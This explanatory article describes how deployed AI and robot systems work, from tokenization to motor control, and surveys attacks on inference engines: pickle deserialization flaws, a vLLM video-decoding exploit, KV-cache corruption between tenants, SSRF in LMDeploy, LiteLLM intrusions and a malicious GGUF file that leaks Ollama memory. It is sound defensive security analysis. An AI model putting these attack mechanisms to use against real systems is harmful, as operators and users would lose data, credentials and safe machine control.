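# Inference engine, weights and actuator: the parts of a deployed AI system and how each can be attacked

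## What are the three parts, and how does a command become a movement?

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software and machinery that put it to use. Some of these systems only produce text on a screen, while others move robot arms, steer vehicles or open valves. A system that acts on physical things has three parts. The inference engine is the software that loads the model, feeds it inputs and computes its outputs. The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The actuator is the motor, valve or other part that turns a command into a physical effect.

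An attacker can attack the inference engine, the weights or the actuator, and the methods have little in common. Breaking into an engine is ordinary computer intrusion. Altering the weights can change what a machine does without changing any of its programs. Taking over an actuator may require no knowledge of AI. But the harm can look the same from outside, such as an arm swinging where it should not, so anyone who wants to prevent it or find its cause has to know what each part does.

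Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) uses "physical AI" to mean systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. One example is Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind claims can control machines from tabletop arms to full-body humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

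Such a system can be divided in other ways. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, treats the AI as one component in a larger system of sensors, data storage and other parts. It sorts the targets into learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. This scheme divides the computing side more finely, since software infrastructure and run-time environments both fall largely within the inference engine. However, hardware here means the processors that do the arithmetic, and no category covers motors and valves. The three-part division is less detailed about computing but includes the actuator.

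### What each part contains

An inference engine is a collection of programs. A loader reads the model file, which is the file or folder that holds the weights, configuration, tokenizer and templates, and places the weights in memory. This is usually the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A scheduler sets the order in which requests run and often groups several to keep the processor busy. Numerical routines do the arithmetic. The KV cache stores intermediate results for text the engine has already processed, so they don't have to be recomputed for every new token. A sampler selects an output using the logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible output before they become probabilities. Not every engine has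 all of these pieces. A small engine for an embedded computer, such as TensorFlow Lite or ONNX Runtime, may serve a single model to a single device and need little scheduling.

The weights are numbers that do nothing until an engine runs them, but they determine nearly all of the system's particular behaviour. The same engine can write poetry with one set of weights and stack boxes with another. OpenVLA, a robot-control model, has about 7 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 14 gigabytes, close to the 15 gigabytes of GPU memory that *OpenVLA* (2024) reports for running the model.

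The device controller sits between the computer and the actuator. It is the electronics and software in the machine that translate commands into signals for the actuator. A motor responds to electric current, so to carry out a command such as "one centimetre to the left", the device controller uses measurements of the joint's position to work out how much current to supply and for how long.

### Where the term "inference engine" comes from

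The term "inference engine" is older than today's neural networks. It comes from expert systems, programs that tried to reproduce a specialist's judgement using written rules. An expert system had a knowledge base, which held facts and if-then rules, and an inference engine, which applied the rules to the facts. In each cycle, the engine matched rules against the known facts, selected one of the matching rules and executed it. The result often went back into the knowledge base as a new fact that could trigger further rules. Given the rule that every human is mortal and the fact that Socrates is human, the engine added the fact that Socrates is mortal. Working from facts to conclusions in this way was called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine started from a question and looked for facts that would settle it.

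The separation made the engine reusable. MYCIN was an early expert system for medical diagnosis. Its developers removed the medical knowledge and named the remaining engine EMYCIN, and other researchers could then supply rules about other subjects.

With neural networks, "inference" came to mean running a trained network on new inputs, as opposed to training it, and the software that runs the network is still called an inference engine. The system is still divided into a general program and replaceable content, but people can no longer check the content by reading it. A doctor could read a rule in a medical knowledge base and object to it, but nobody can read through 7 billion weights and notice that some of them are wrong. This makes tampering with the content harder to find than it was in a rule base.

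### One instruction, from text to motor

OpenVLA is a good worked example because every step is simple and public. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers at Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions built it by further training an existing model for images and text on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations.

Suppose a user types "put the carrot in the bowl". The tokenizer converts the sentence into token numbers. The camera picture, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, goes to two image encoders with about 600 million weights in total, which turn small patches of the picture into lists of numbers. A small network called a projector then converts those lists into the same format as the lists that represent words. The main part of the model, the language model Llama 2, receives the picture and the sentence together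 as one long sequence.

Most of the work from here on is multiplication. If *x* is a list of numbers that enters a layer and *W* is that layer's table of weights, the engine computes outputs of the form

*y*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + *W*ᵢ₃*x*₃ + …

and passes them through simple non-linear functions to further layers. Other operations combine information from different positions in the sequence, and those are the operations whose intermediate results the KV cache stores. After the last layer the model has produced one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The engine turns logits *z* into probabilities with the formula *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ). If only three tokens were in play, with logits of 3, 5 and 2, their probabilities would be about 11%, 84% and 4%. A sampler that always takes the likeliest token would pick the one with a logit of 5.

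In a chatbot, a token would be a piece of a word. OpenVLA needed 256 tokens that stand for movements, but the Llama tokenizer reserves only 100 places for new tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 least used entries in the vocabulary. A number that used to mean a rare piece of text now means a position on a scale. Nothing in the number itself marks the difference, and it becomes a movement only because later software treats it as one.

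The scheme came from Google's earlier robot models. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" as an example of an action written as text by the model RT-2. A language model could also answer a robot task with ordinary words, which no arm can execute, so *RT-2* (2023) describes limiting the sampler to valid action tokens during robot tasks. The inference engine enforces this limit, because the weights alone do not guarantee a valid action.

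OpenVLA produces seven tokens for each action. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), which used the model on real robots, gives their meaning: changes in the gripper's position, changes in its rotation, and whether the gripper is open or closed. For each of these quantities the developers took the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the values in the training data and cut it into 256 equal bins, numbered 0 to 255. To get back from a bin *b* to a physical quantity, the software can take the middle of the bin:

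displacement = low + ((*b* + 0.5) / 256) × (high − low)

If sideways movement has an illustrative range of −2 cm to +2 cm and the sampler picks bin 192, the displacement is −2 + (192.5 / 256) × 4, or about 1.0 cm. Each bin is about 0.16 mm wide, which is fine enough for handling carrots. RT-2 used the smallest and largest values in the data as the ends of the range. OpenVLA changed this because a few extreme movements could stretch the range. If one bad recording widened it to ±20 cm, each bin would cover about 1.6 mm and the arm would move in coarser steps.

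As a side effect, the bins also limit how far each command can move the gripper, which matters for safety. With this range, no single command can move it more than 2 cm sideways, whatever the model outputs. At six commands a second, that limits its sideways speed to about 12 cm per second. But the limit depends on the two end values, which are constants outside the weights, and anyone who could alter them would rescale every movement.

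OpenVLA's outputs are relative, so to turn "1.0 cm" into motion, the software adds that displacement to the gripper's current position to get a target. It then uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that would put the gripper there. For a single straight arm 50 cm long, moving the tip sideways by 1 cm means turning the joint by 0.02 radians, a little over one degree. Real arms have six or seven joints, so the calculation is longer, but the principle is the same.

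A common way to carry out the turn is proportional-derivative control. The device controller computes a turning force

*u* = *K*ₚ (target angle − measured angle) − *K*_d × (measured speed)

and sends the motor the current that produces it. The first term pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, and the second brakes the joint so that it does not overshoot. *K*ₚ and *K*_d are constants that an engineer tunes for the machine. The controller repeats this calculation many times for every command it receives from the model. The joint turns, the camera takes a new picture, and the process begins again. On one high-end consumer GPU OpenVLA completed it about six times a second.

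A device controller sits between the weights and the motor. It receives a short list of numbers, and a basic controller cannot check whether a model computed them or somebody else sent them.

### How models of 2025 and 2026 produce actions

Cutting each quantity into bins slows the model down. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calculates that a model that plans a chunk of *H* steps in advance, with *d* quantities per step, must produce *H* × *d* tokens. Fifty steps of seven quantities would take 350. OpenVLA produced about 42 tokens a second (six actions of seven tokens each), so at that pace a fifty-step chunk would take about eight seconds. This rough estimate is probably too high, because part of the time for each action goes into processing the picture. But a robot that takes fifty steps a second would use up the chunk in one second, and no plausible correction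 would bring the estimate down that far.

Developers have responded in two ways. One is to keep tokens but have each encode more of the movement. The FAST method applies a discrete cosine transform to the whole chunk, which rewrites a movement over time as a sum of slow and fast waves. Smooth movements need only a few of these waves, so the chunk fits in far fewer tokens. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, credits FAST with letting token-based models handle highly dexterous tasks, where simple binning works poorly.

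The other response is to drop tokens from the output altogether. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares FAST with three designs that output continuous numbers. One of them attaches a small network that predicts all the numbers of a chunk directly. The remaining two use flow matching, which *ActionCache* (2026) describes as the basis of a prominent class of recent models. A flow-matching model begins with a chunk *A* of random numbers and improves it in a few steps. At each step a network *v* computes a direction from the current chunk, the stage *τ* of the process and the information *c* extracted from images and text, and the engine moves the chunk a little way along it:

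*A* ← *A* + (1/*n*) × *v*(*A*, *τ*, *c*), repeated *n* times

If one entry starts at −0.6 cm and the right value is 1.0 cm, five equal steps of 0.32 cm would get it there.

The company Physical Intelligence built its model π0.7 in this way. *π0.7* (2026) describes a model with about 5 billion weights, of which 860 million form an "action expert" that generates chunks of fifty steps in five rounds of refinement. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the fifty steps before switching to a new chunk. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at a time the arm follows commands that the engine computed from an older picture. A proportional-derivative controller of the kind described above applies the output. When the model specifies gripper positions instead of joint angles, inverse kinematics first converts them to joint angles. This last part of the path has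 changed very little since OpenVLA.

Some of these models still use tokens. The developers of π0.7 train its main body on FAST tokens and keep the action expert's training signal from altering it. According to *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026), discrete tokens cause long delays when a robot is running, but training with them is efficient and preserves more of what the underlying model learned from images and text.

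A flow-matching model has no logits on the path to the motor and no sampler choosing among action tokens, so an attack that works by shifting the scores of those tokens would need a different point of entry. The engine instead runs a loop of numerical steps and uses a source of random numbers, both of which affect where the arm goes.

Newer systems also contain more than one model. When π0.7 runs with all its aids, a second model breaks "clean up the kitchen" into smaller instructions such as "open the fridge door", and a third generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These run alongside the main model, which uses their latest results. The text input includes a requested speed and quality as well as the task. "The weights" of such a robot are therefore several sets of numbers, and some of the main model's instructions come from other models. *InternW0* (2026),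 another system from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reuses the intermediate results in its KV cache from one action update to the next and adapts them to new observations, instead of predicting the future afresh each time. An error in the cache could presumably affect more than one movement.

### What an attacker may want, and from where

Security engineers usually sort harms under three properties that a system ought to keep. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that data and programs are as their owners left them, and that commands come from whoever is entitled to give them. Availability means that the system works when somebody needs it. Smith and Ingram also point to a finer list, Microsoft's STRIDE, which other researchers have adapted to AI. It consists of spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation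 of privilege. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service correspond closely to the loss of integrity, confidentiality and availability, respectively.

The reason to keep weights confidential is largely financial. Training OpenVLA took 14 days on 64 data-centre GPUs, while copying its 15 gigabytes of weights takes minutes. OpenVLA's developers published its weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but most companies keep theirs private. The inference engine also handles confidential data, such as users' requests and, in a robot, pictures from inside a home or factory.

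A loss of integrity moves the arm to the wrong place. This can be hard to notice because robot models often fail even when nobody has tampered with them. In one set of eight tasks, the unmodified OpenVLA succeeded in 71% of trials, so a single failure, such as dropping a carrot on the floor, is very weak evidence of tampering.

Availability is a stricter requirement for a robot than for a chatbot, because a command that arrives late can be wrong. The OpenVLA developers came across this by accident when they stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. With 8-bit numbers, the success rate on those eight tasks fell from 71% to 58%, but with the even less precise 4-bit numbers it was 72%. Lower precision could not explain why only the 8-bit version did worse, but speed could. On the GPU they used, the 8-bit version produced only 1.2 commands a second and the 4-bit version 3, while the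 training data for the tasks came from a robot controlled at 5 commands a second. Each success rate rests on 80 trials and has a standard error of about 5 points, so the drop is suggestive rather than certain. Offline tests support the speed explanation, since the 8-bit version predicted tokens about as accurately as the original. Smith and Ingram list slowing a system down among the aims of attackers who target AI, and for a robot that alone may be enough to make it fail its task.

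What an attacker can do depends on their access. The user of a service can send inputs and observe outputs. Someone who reaches the engine over a network, through a connection the operator left open by accident, starts with much the same access. Researchers call an attack "black-box" if it relies only on such queries and "white-box" if the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. Published weights blur this distinction, since anyone who guesses that a robot runs OpenVLA can download the model and study it.

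A supplier of software or data has access before the system starts. The supplier may have written a library inside the engine, uploaded a model file to a public repository or contributed to a training set, and does not need to know who will use it. Smith and Ingram stress how common it is to depend on such suppliers. Most organisations cannot afford to collect and label their own data, so they use outside datasets, and developers similarly take trained models from public repositories.

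A tenant of the same machine is a customer who rents part of a computer that also runs someone else's model. The tenant has no permission to read the other user's data, but the two may share memory chips or a processor, and their separation depends on how well the hardware and software maintain it.

A person near the device can reach its ports, cables and radio links. They can also put something in front of its camera, which doesn't break any of the three parts.

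Smith and Ingram judge that for an attacker with access, breaking into the AI part of a system is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the academic literature. Who has that access depends on how the system is deployed. OpenVLA's developers released a server program so that the model could run on a distant computer and stream actions to the robot. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a test version of a service in which customers' own robots take their actions from models hosted in the cloud. Under that arrangement, a visitor standing beside the arm has no physical access to the engine or the weights, and a tenant in the data centre has none to the motor. However, the commands for every movement now travel over the connection between the two sites.

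## How can an attacker break into the inference engine?

An engine that serves robots or users over a network has to accept messages from other computers. Anyone who can send it a message might be able to break in, even without knowing anything about machine learning. The worst outcome is remote code execution, where the attacker can run programs of their choice on the engine's computer. Less serious flaws let an attacker read data, corrupt other users' results or stop the service.

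### Messages that run code when the engine decodes them

A large model often doesn't fit on one GPU, so the engine runs as several programs, sometimes on several computers, that constantly exchange data. Programs hold data as objects in memory, but a network carries only bytes, so the sender has to convert each object into bytes. The receiver then rebuilds the object from those bytes, a step called deserialization.

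Developers write most large engines at least partly in Python, whose built-in format for this purpose is pickle. A pickled object is a list of instructions for rebuilding the original, which can include calling a named function with given arguments. Python needs this because some objects can only be rebuilt by running code. However, the sender chooses the function, so an attacker can name one that starts another program. That program starts on the receiver's computer during decoding, before the receiver has an object to inspect. JSON, a common text format, can describe only numbers, text, lists and similar data, so a JSON message cannot call a function.

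Pickle is reasonably safe between programs that trust each other. In 2024 Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks, found it on a network connection in Llama Stack, Meta's set of tools for running its models. Llama Stack used the messaging library ZeroMQ, which has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one call. The connection did not check who was sending, so anyone who could reach it could run code.

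Oligo's researchers then found nearly identical code in the popular open-source engines vLLM and SGLang, and in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Much of it had spread by copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a comment that it was "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo published these findings in November 2025 and named the pattern ShadowMQ. By then the developers had responded as follows.

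| Software | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON (October 2024) |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine design without the flaw the default (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a format for plain data (June 2025) |
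| SGLang | None yet | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

SGLang's developers have since fixed three pickle vulnerabilities in version 0.5.10, according to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Orca Security, whose researcher found the vulnerabilities, says two of them let an attacker run code remotely without logging in, but only if an operator has exposed certain optional features to the network.

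It is unclear how many engines outsiders could have broken into this way. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, and says that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. But many programs unrelated to AI use ZeroMQ, and an open connection is dangerous only if the program behind it unpickles what arrives. The vLLM flaw was also harder to use than the others. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in the public vulnerability database OSV (2026), an attacker first had to take over the main computer of a vLLM cluster or redirect its network traffic. The flaw then let them spread to the other computers.

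The same flaw kept appearing after these fixes. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes pickle combined with an unauthenticated ZeroMQ connection in KTransformers, another engine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported the flaw in July in a different part of SGLang. LMDeploy, an engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had it too. Its developers had included a check that each message was of the expected type, but VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that the check ran only after decoding, when any code in the message had already run. LMDeploy 0.16.0 fixes this.

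On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed another case in LMCache, an add-on that lets several engine processes share a KV cache. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the flaw goes back to a version from October 2025, the month before Oligo published its report. By default LMCache accepts connections only from its own computer, but the developers' example configuration for clusters gives it an address that other machines can reach. No fixed version existed on the day of disclosure. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), published nine days later, lists only versions before 0.5.6 as vulnerable, so 0.5.6 presumably contains the fix.

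Severity scores for such flaws depend on assumptions about exposure. JFrog's score of 9.8 out of 10 for the LMCache flaw applies to a server that other machines can reach. The Hacker News (2025) noted that the original Llama Stack flaw has two scores, 6.3 and 9.3.

### Requests that the engine mishandles

Most of the pickle flaws affect connections that only the engine's own components should use. An operator can close those connections to outsiders, but a public service still has to accept requests from strangers. Text in those requests is fairly simple to turn into tokens, but pictures and video need large decoding libraries with a long history of memory errors.

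CVE-2026-22778, a vulnerability in vLLM, combines two such errors. It affects servers that run a video model, according to the project's advisory, which is reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). An attacker sends a request with a link to a video, which the server downloads and decodes.

The more serious error is in the code that decodes JPEG2000 images, which vLLM takes from widely used video libraries. A malformed file makes the decoder write more data than fits in the memory reserved for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of code the program will run later, the attacker can replace it with another address and take control. Operating systems make this difficult by placing programs at random locations in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write. The other error removed this obstacle, because when vLLM's image library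 failed to read an input, its error message revealed a memory address from which an attacker could work out where other code and data were.

Together, the two errors let an attacker run code on the server remotely, and they have a combined severity score of 9.8. A standard vLLM installation required no login, and setting an access key didn't block the attack because one route into the server processed a request's contents before checking the key. The flaw affects only servers that run a video model, from version 0.8.3 until the developers fixed it in 0.14.1.

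The attack happens during decoding and never involves the model. Someone standing in front of a robot's camera could not use it, because the flaw requires control over the file's bytes. They can change what the picture shows, but the robot's own software writes the file. A cloud service that accepts video files from customers is more exposed.

Some requests can only crash the engine. The Hacker News reported that before version 0.30.0, released on 22 September 2026, a single request with one malformed value could crash vLLM when it ran with LMCache's separate cache server. The flaw has a severity score of 6.5 and does not let the attacker run code.

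### Users who share an engine

An engine that groups many users' requests can also reuse entries in the KV cache when two requests begin with the same text. It must keep track of which entries belong to which request. If it gives one request an entry that belongs to another, the model continues from the wrong intermediate results.

In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for errors of this kind with a fuzzer called GRIEF. A fuzzer tries many variations of an input on software and checks for failures. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, but GRIEF varies a timed series of requests, changing when each one arrives, how long it is, which ones share an opening and when a client cancels. It monitors delays, memory use and the state of the cache, and further varies the series that put the engine under unusual strain.

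Crashes are easy to recognise, but wrong outputs are not, because a healthy engine can also give different answers to the same question. Small rounding differences can tip the choice between two tokens with nearly equal logits. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious series with the sampler's randomness turned off and looks for the first token that differs from the original output. It then computes

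Δ = log *p*(new token) − log *p*(original token)

using the probabilities from the replay. Suppose the new token has a probability of 41% and the original one 40%. Then Δ is about 0.02, and GRIEF dismisses the difference as rounding. With probabilities of 90% and 0.1%, Δ is about 6.8, and rounding is a very unlikely explanation. The engine probably computed one of the two outputs from the wrong data.

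Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who is an ordinary customer, sending valid requests through the documented interface with no access to the computer or the weights. After eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang, they report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The engines' developers confirmed 10 of them, and two have received CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown lists seven cases of corrupted data or failed isolation, four of severe slowdown and two of crashes. These add up to only 13, though the confirmed cases do add up to 10.

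One of the flaws with a CVE number lets an attacker corrupt other users' answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving the language model Qwen3-8B arithmetic problems. In one, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 more from her own mother. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly answered 87. When it ran alongside the attacker's request, the model answered 63 in all ten trials, leaving the first 24 out of the sum. Its explanation was fluent, and the server reported no error. Running the problem alongside a normal request did not change the answer, so sharing the engine was not enough to cause the error.

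The attacker had little control over the result. When the researchers replaced the text of the attacking request with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed identical to the last bit. The researchers also don't assume that the attacker can pick a particular victim. The flaw is therefore useful for sabotage, but much less useful for making a system produce a chosen output.

In the slowdown experiment, eight clients used a vLLM server while an attacker repeated a single valid request, one at a time. Before the attack, the clients' median wait for the first token of a reply was 12.1 milliseconds. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The paper reports a 1,361-fold increase, although the two medians would give about 1,550. The server stayed up and reported no errors, and normal speed returned when the attacker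 stopped. The attacker's request made extra work for the one loop that drives all requests, and the operating system kept suspending that loop, which left the GPU idle.

Such a delay is a nuisance for a chatbot's users, but a robot running π0.7 needs a new chunk of movements at least every half second. If its model ran in the cloud on an engine with this flaw, an 18.8-second wait would leave the robot without commands for most of that time.

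GRIEF found one of the crashes, in SGLang, after about two minutes. Each request in the series that caused it was valid on its own, and only the combination crashed the engine. The crash came some time after these requests, so the logs just before it showed mostly normal activity.

Zhao and colleagues ran all of these experiments on their own servers, mainly with very small models, and did not test any commercial service. A provider that limits how often customers can send requests, or gives each large customer a separate engine, might be much less vulnerable.

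*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 929 bugs that users and developers had reported in five engines by December 2024. These are ordinary bugs, and an attacker could probably exploit only some of them. Only 1% were classified as "silent errors". About 65% caused crashes, 13% produced unexpected output, and the rest disabled a feature, slowed the engine down or made it hang.

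But the 1% doesn't measure how often an engine gives wrong answers without warning, because Liu and colleagues reserve "silent error" for hidden internal faults, such as a conversion tool that writes a damaged model file without complaint, and count wrong answers as unexpected output. Of the 102 bugs that produced wrong tokens, 37 showed up as garbled characters, which anybody would notice. Another 17 gave different outputs under different conditions even with randomness turned off, which is closer to what GRIEF found. In one bug from the wider set, parallel workers in the engine llama.cpp could interfere with each other because they shared a variable that the sampler used. More importantly, people only report failures that they notice. A plausible answer of 63 would rarely lead to a bug report, so the true share of silent failures is probably higher, though these data don't show by how much.

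### What a successful attacker can do

An attacker with remote code execution can do whatever the engine's process can do. They can read users' prompts and pictures, which the engine has to hold in readable form to process. They can copy the weights, since the engine has loaded them. They can also alter outputs on their way to the user or the device controller, or shut the service down.

Attackers who break into the engine also gain access to the computer it runs on. Oligo lists stealing secrets, moving on to other internal systems and mining cryptocurrency on the GPUs among the likely uses. The damage depends on the privileges the operator gave the process. LMCache runs with full administrator rights in its official packages, according to JFrog, so code that enters through it starts with control of everything inside its container, the partly separated environment the package runs in.

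A flaw can expose valuable data even if it doesn't let an attacker run code. The Hacker News reported in *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) that an attacker could use a crafted model file to make the engine Ollama leak its memory, which might contain access keys and other users' conversations.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The evidence on ShadowMQ, CVE-2026-22778 and GRIEF comes from researchers. For example, Oligo demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not report an attack on a real operator. There is evidence of attackers targeting other flaws.

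The clearest example of a flaw in an engine itself comes from LMDeploy. Like many engines for vision models, it lets a user send the web address of a picture, which the server fetches. LMDeploy did not check where the address pointed, so a user could make the server contact machines on its internal network, which outsiders cannot reach directly. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

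The flaw appeared in GitHub's main list of advisories on 21 April 2026, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). Sysdig, a security company, set up a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server that records what attackers do. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the listing, although no ready-made attack code was public. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, using some to try to obtain the server's Amazon cloud credentials and find databases on the same machine. The attacker used another to test a command that can cut the link between cooperating engines.

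Sysdig concludes that attackers can now build an attack from the text of an advisory within hours, and that language models help them do it. The speed is a little less striking because LMDeploy's developers had posted the advisory on their project page three days earlier. The conclusion is also based on one session from one address, against a server with nothing to steal. But the attacker clearly knew what tends to run alongside an inference engine.

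Attackers have done more with software that sits beside the engine. One example is LiteLLM, a gateway that passes applications' requests to models from many providers and therefore stores the access keys for all those providers. A flaw disclosed in April 2026, CVE-2026-42271, let anyone with a LiteLLM key, even a low-privilege one, run programs on the gateway's computer. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were using the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Researchers at Horizon3.ai found that a separate flaw in a web library removed the need for a key, though nobody has confirmed that attackers combined the two flaws. Earlier, in March, a group called TeamPCP had published malicious versions of LiteLLM in the public repository from which Python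 programmers install software.

The attacks continued in the second half of the year. In September, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that honeypots run by the security company Wiz had recorded attacks on LiteLLM and on MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools. The attackers stole credentials, ran commands and mined cryptocurrency. In October, TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* described two more LiteLLM flaws, which Check Point's researchers had found, but it did not report any attacks that used them.

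Langflow, a tool for assembling AI applications from ready-made blocks, also had a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code there without logging in. In May 2025 CISA added it to the catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

In the cases reported in any detail, the attackers mostly wanted credentials and computing power, which they could sell or use regardless of what the model does. This fits ordinary computer crime better than an interest in a model's outputs or a robot's movements. It may also reflect the kinds of attackers that honeypots can attract, since honeypots are usually servers with no physical machine attached.

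### Defences and their limits

Authentication would have stopped strangers from exploiting most of the pickle flaws. NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM attaches a short code to each message, computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation before unpickling and rejects the message if the codes differ. An attacker cannot produce a valid code without the key, but can once they control a computer that holds it. Authentication also does not stop the attacker in the GRIEF study, who is a paying customer, and it did little against the LiteLLM flaw, which an attacker could exploit with any customer's or employee's key.

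Network isolation reduces the number of machines that can send messages to the engine. Oligo advises operators not to let ZeroMQ accept connections on every network interface. JFrog gives similar advice for LMCache but warns that a firewall only lowers the risk, since any machine it lets through can still run code. Isolation can also restrict the engine's outgoing connections. Sysdig recommends letting engines contact only the storage that holds their model files and the systems that collect their logs. It also recommends a stricter version of Amazon's credential service that first requires a kind of request the LMDeploy flaw could not send. Neither measure would have stopped the attacker from sending requests, but both would have limited what the server could fetch. An engine that controls robots from another site still has to accept outside connections, so it cannot be completely isolated.

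Replacing pickle with a format such as JSON or msgpack is a more thorough remedy, because it removes the ability to call functions. Developers have to define how to convert each kind of object to plain data, which is more work than calling pickle and probably explains why they keep returning to it. A safe format also needs a sound decoder. JPEG2000 files contain only image data, but a mistake in the decoder was still enough to let an attacker take over vLLM.

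Patching fixes the flaw itself, but often too late. CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks to deal with the LiteLLM flaw, while the attacker Sysdig described needed about half a day. Operators may also not know they are running LiteLLM, because, as TechRadar notes, other products include it. Copied code causes further delay, because fixing the original does not fix the copies. vLLM's developers dealt with their flaw in May 2025, but six months later the copy in SGLang still had only partial fixes.

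None of these measures prevents one customer's valid request from disturbing another's. Until the developers find and fix the bugs that allow this, an operator can give each customer a separate engine, but then loses the savings from sharing one.

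## Can a model file attack the engine that loads it?

Most of the attacks on engines described so far arrive over a network, but an operator can also introduce one by downloading a model. Weights are only numbers, so to use them an engine also needs to know how many there are, how to arrange them, how the layers connect and how to format a user's message. The model file supplies all of this, so whoever writes the file controls much of what the engine does while loading it.

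GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own hardware, stores a model's weights and settings in a single file. The file starts with a header that gives the number of tensors, the tables that hold the weights, and lists settings for the architecture, the tokenizer and the layout of conversations. An entry for each tensor follows, with its name, dimensions, number type and the position of its data. The weights come last. Other models come as a folder, with the weights in some files and the settings in others.

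Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). The companies that train models usually publish them at full precision, and other people convert them to smaller GGUF files, so users often download a model from someone who had no part in making it.

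### A tensor larger than its data

The Ollama flaw mentioned earlier, CVE-2026-7482, arose because the engine accepted a size given in the model file without checking it. The security company Cyera discovered the flaw and described it in *Bleeding Llama* (2026).

An Ollama user can upload a GGUF file and have the server convert its weights to a different precision. Ollama calculated how many numbers to convert by multiplying the dimensions in the tensor's entry (27 for a 3 × 3 × 3 tensor), but it did not check that the file contained that many. In Cyera's demonstration, the entry's dimensions multiplied to one million, while the file held only a fraction of that many numbers. If the file held 1,000 numbers of two bytes each, the engine would read 2 kilobytes of the tensor's data and then almost 2 megabytes of whatever was next to it in memory. Go, the language Ollama is written in, normally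 stops a program from reading past the end of its data, but the conversion code used a feature that bypasses this protection.

The engine then treated the stray bytes as weights and wrote them into a new model file. Most conversions would have garbled the bytes, but Cyera found one that kept them readable. Ollama can also upload models, and the attacker could use this feature to send the file to a server of their choice. The attack took three requests and required no password.

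Cyera demonstrated the attack on a server with three other users and recovered users' messages, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and environment variables, where programs often keep access keys. MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), lists the same kinds of data. It gives the flaw a severity score of 9.1 and records no direct effect on integrity, which means an attacker could read the server's memory but not change the weights or the answers. Stolen keys might still give access to other systems.

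Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet, but does not explain how it reached that number or say how many of them ran a vulnerable version. According to MITRE's entry, Ollama by default accepts connections only from its own computer, but many operators use a documented setting that opens it to others. This contradicts Cyera's claim that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default. On 4 May 2026 CISA recorded no known exploitation.

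Ollama 0.17.1 fixes the flaw by checking that no tensor extends past the end of the file. The fix became public in February, but the CVE entry appeared only in May, so for more than two months operators had little reason to treat the update as urgent.

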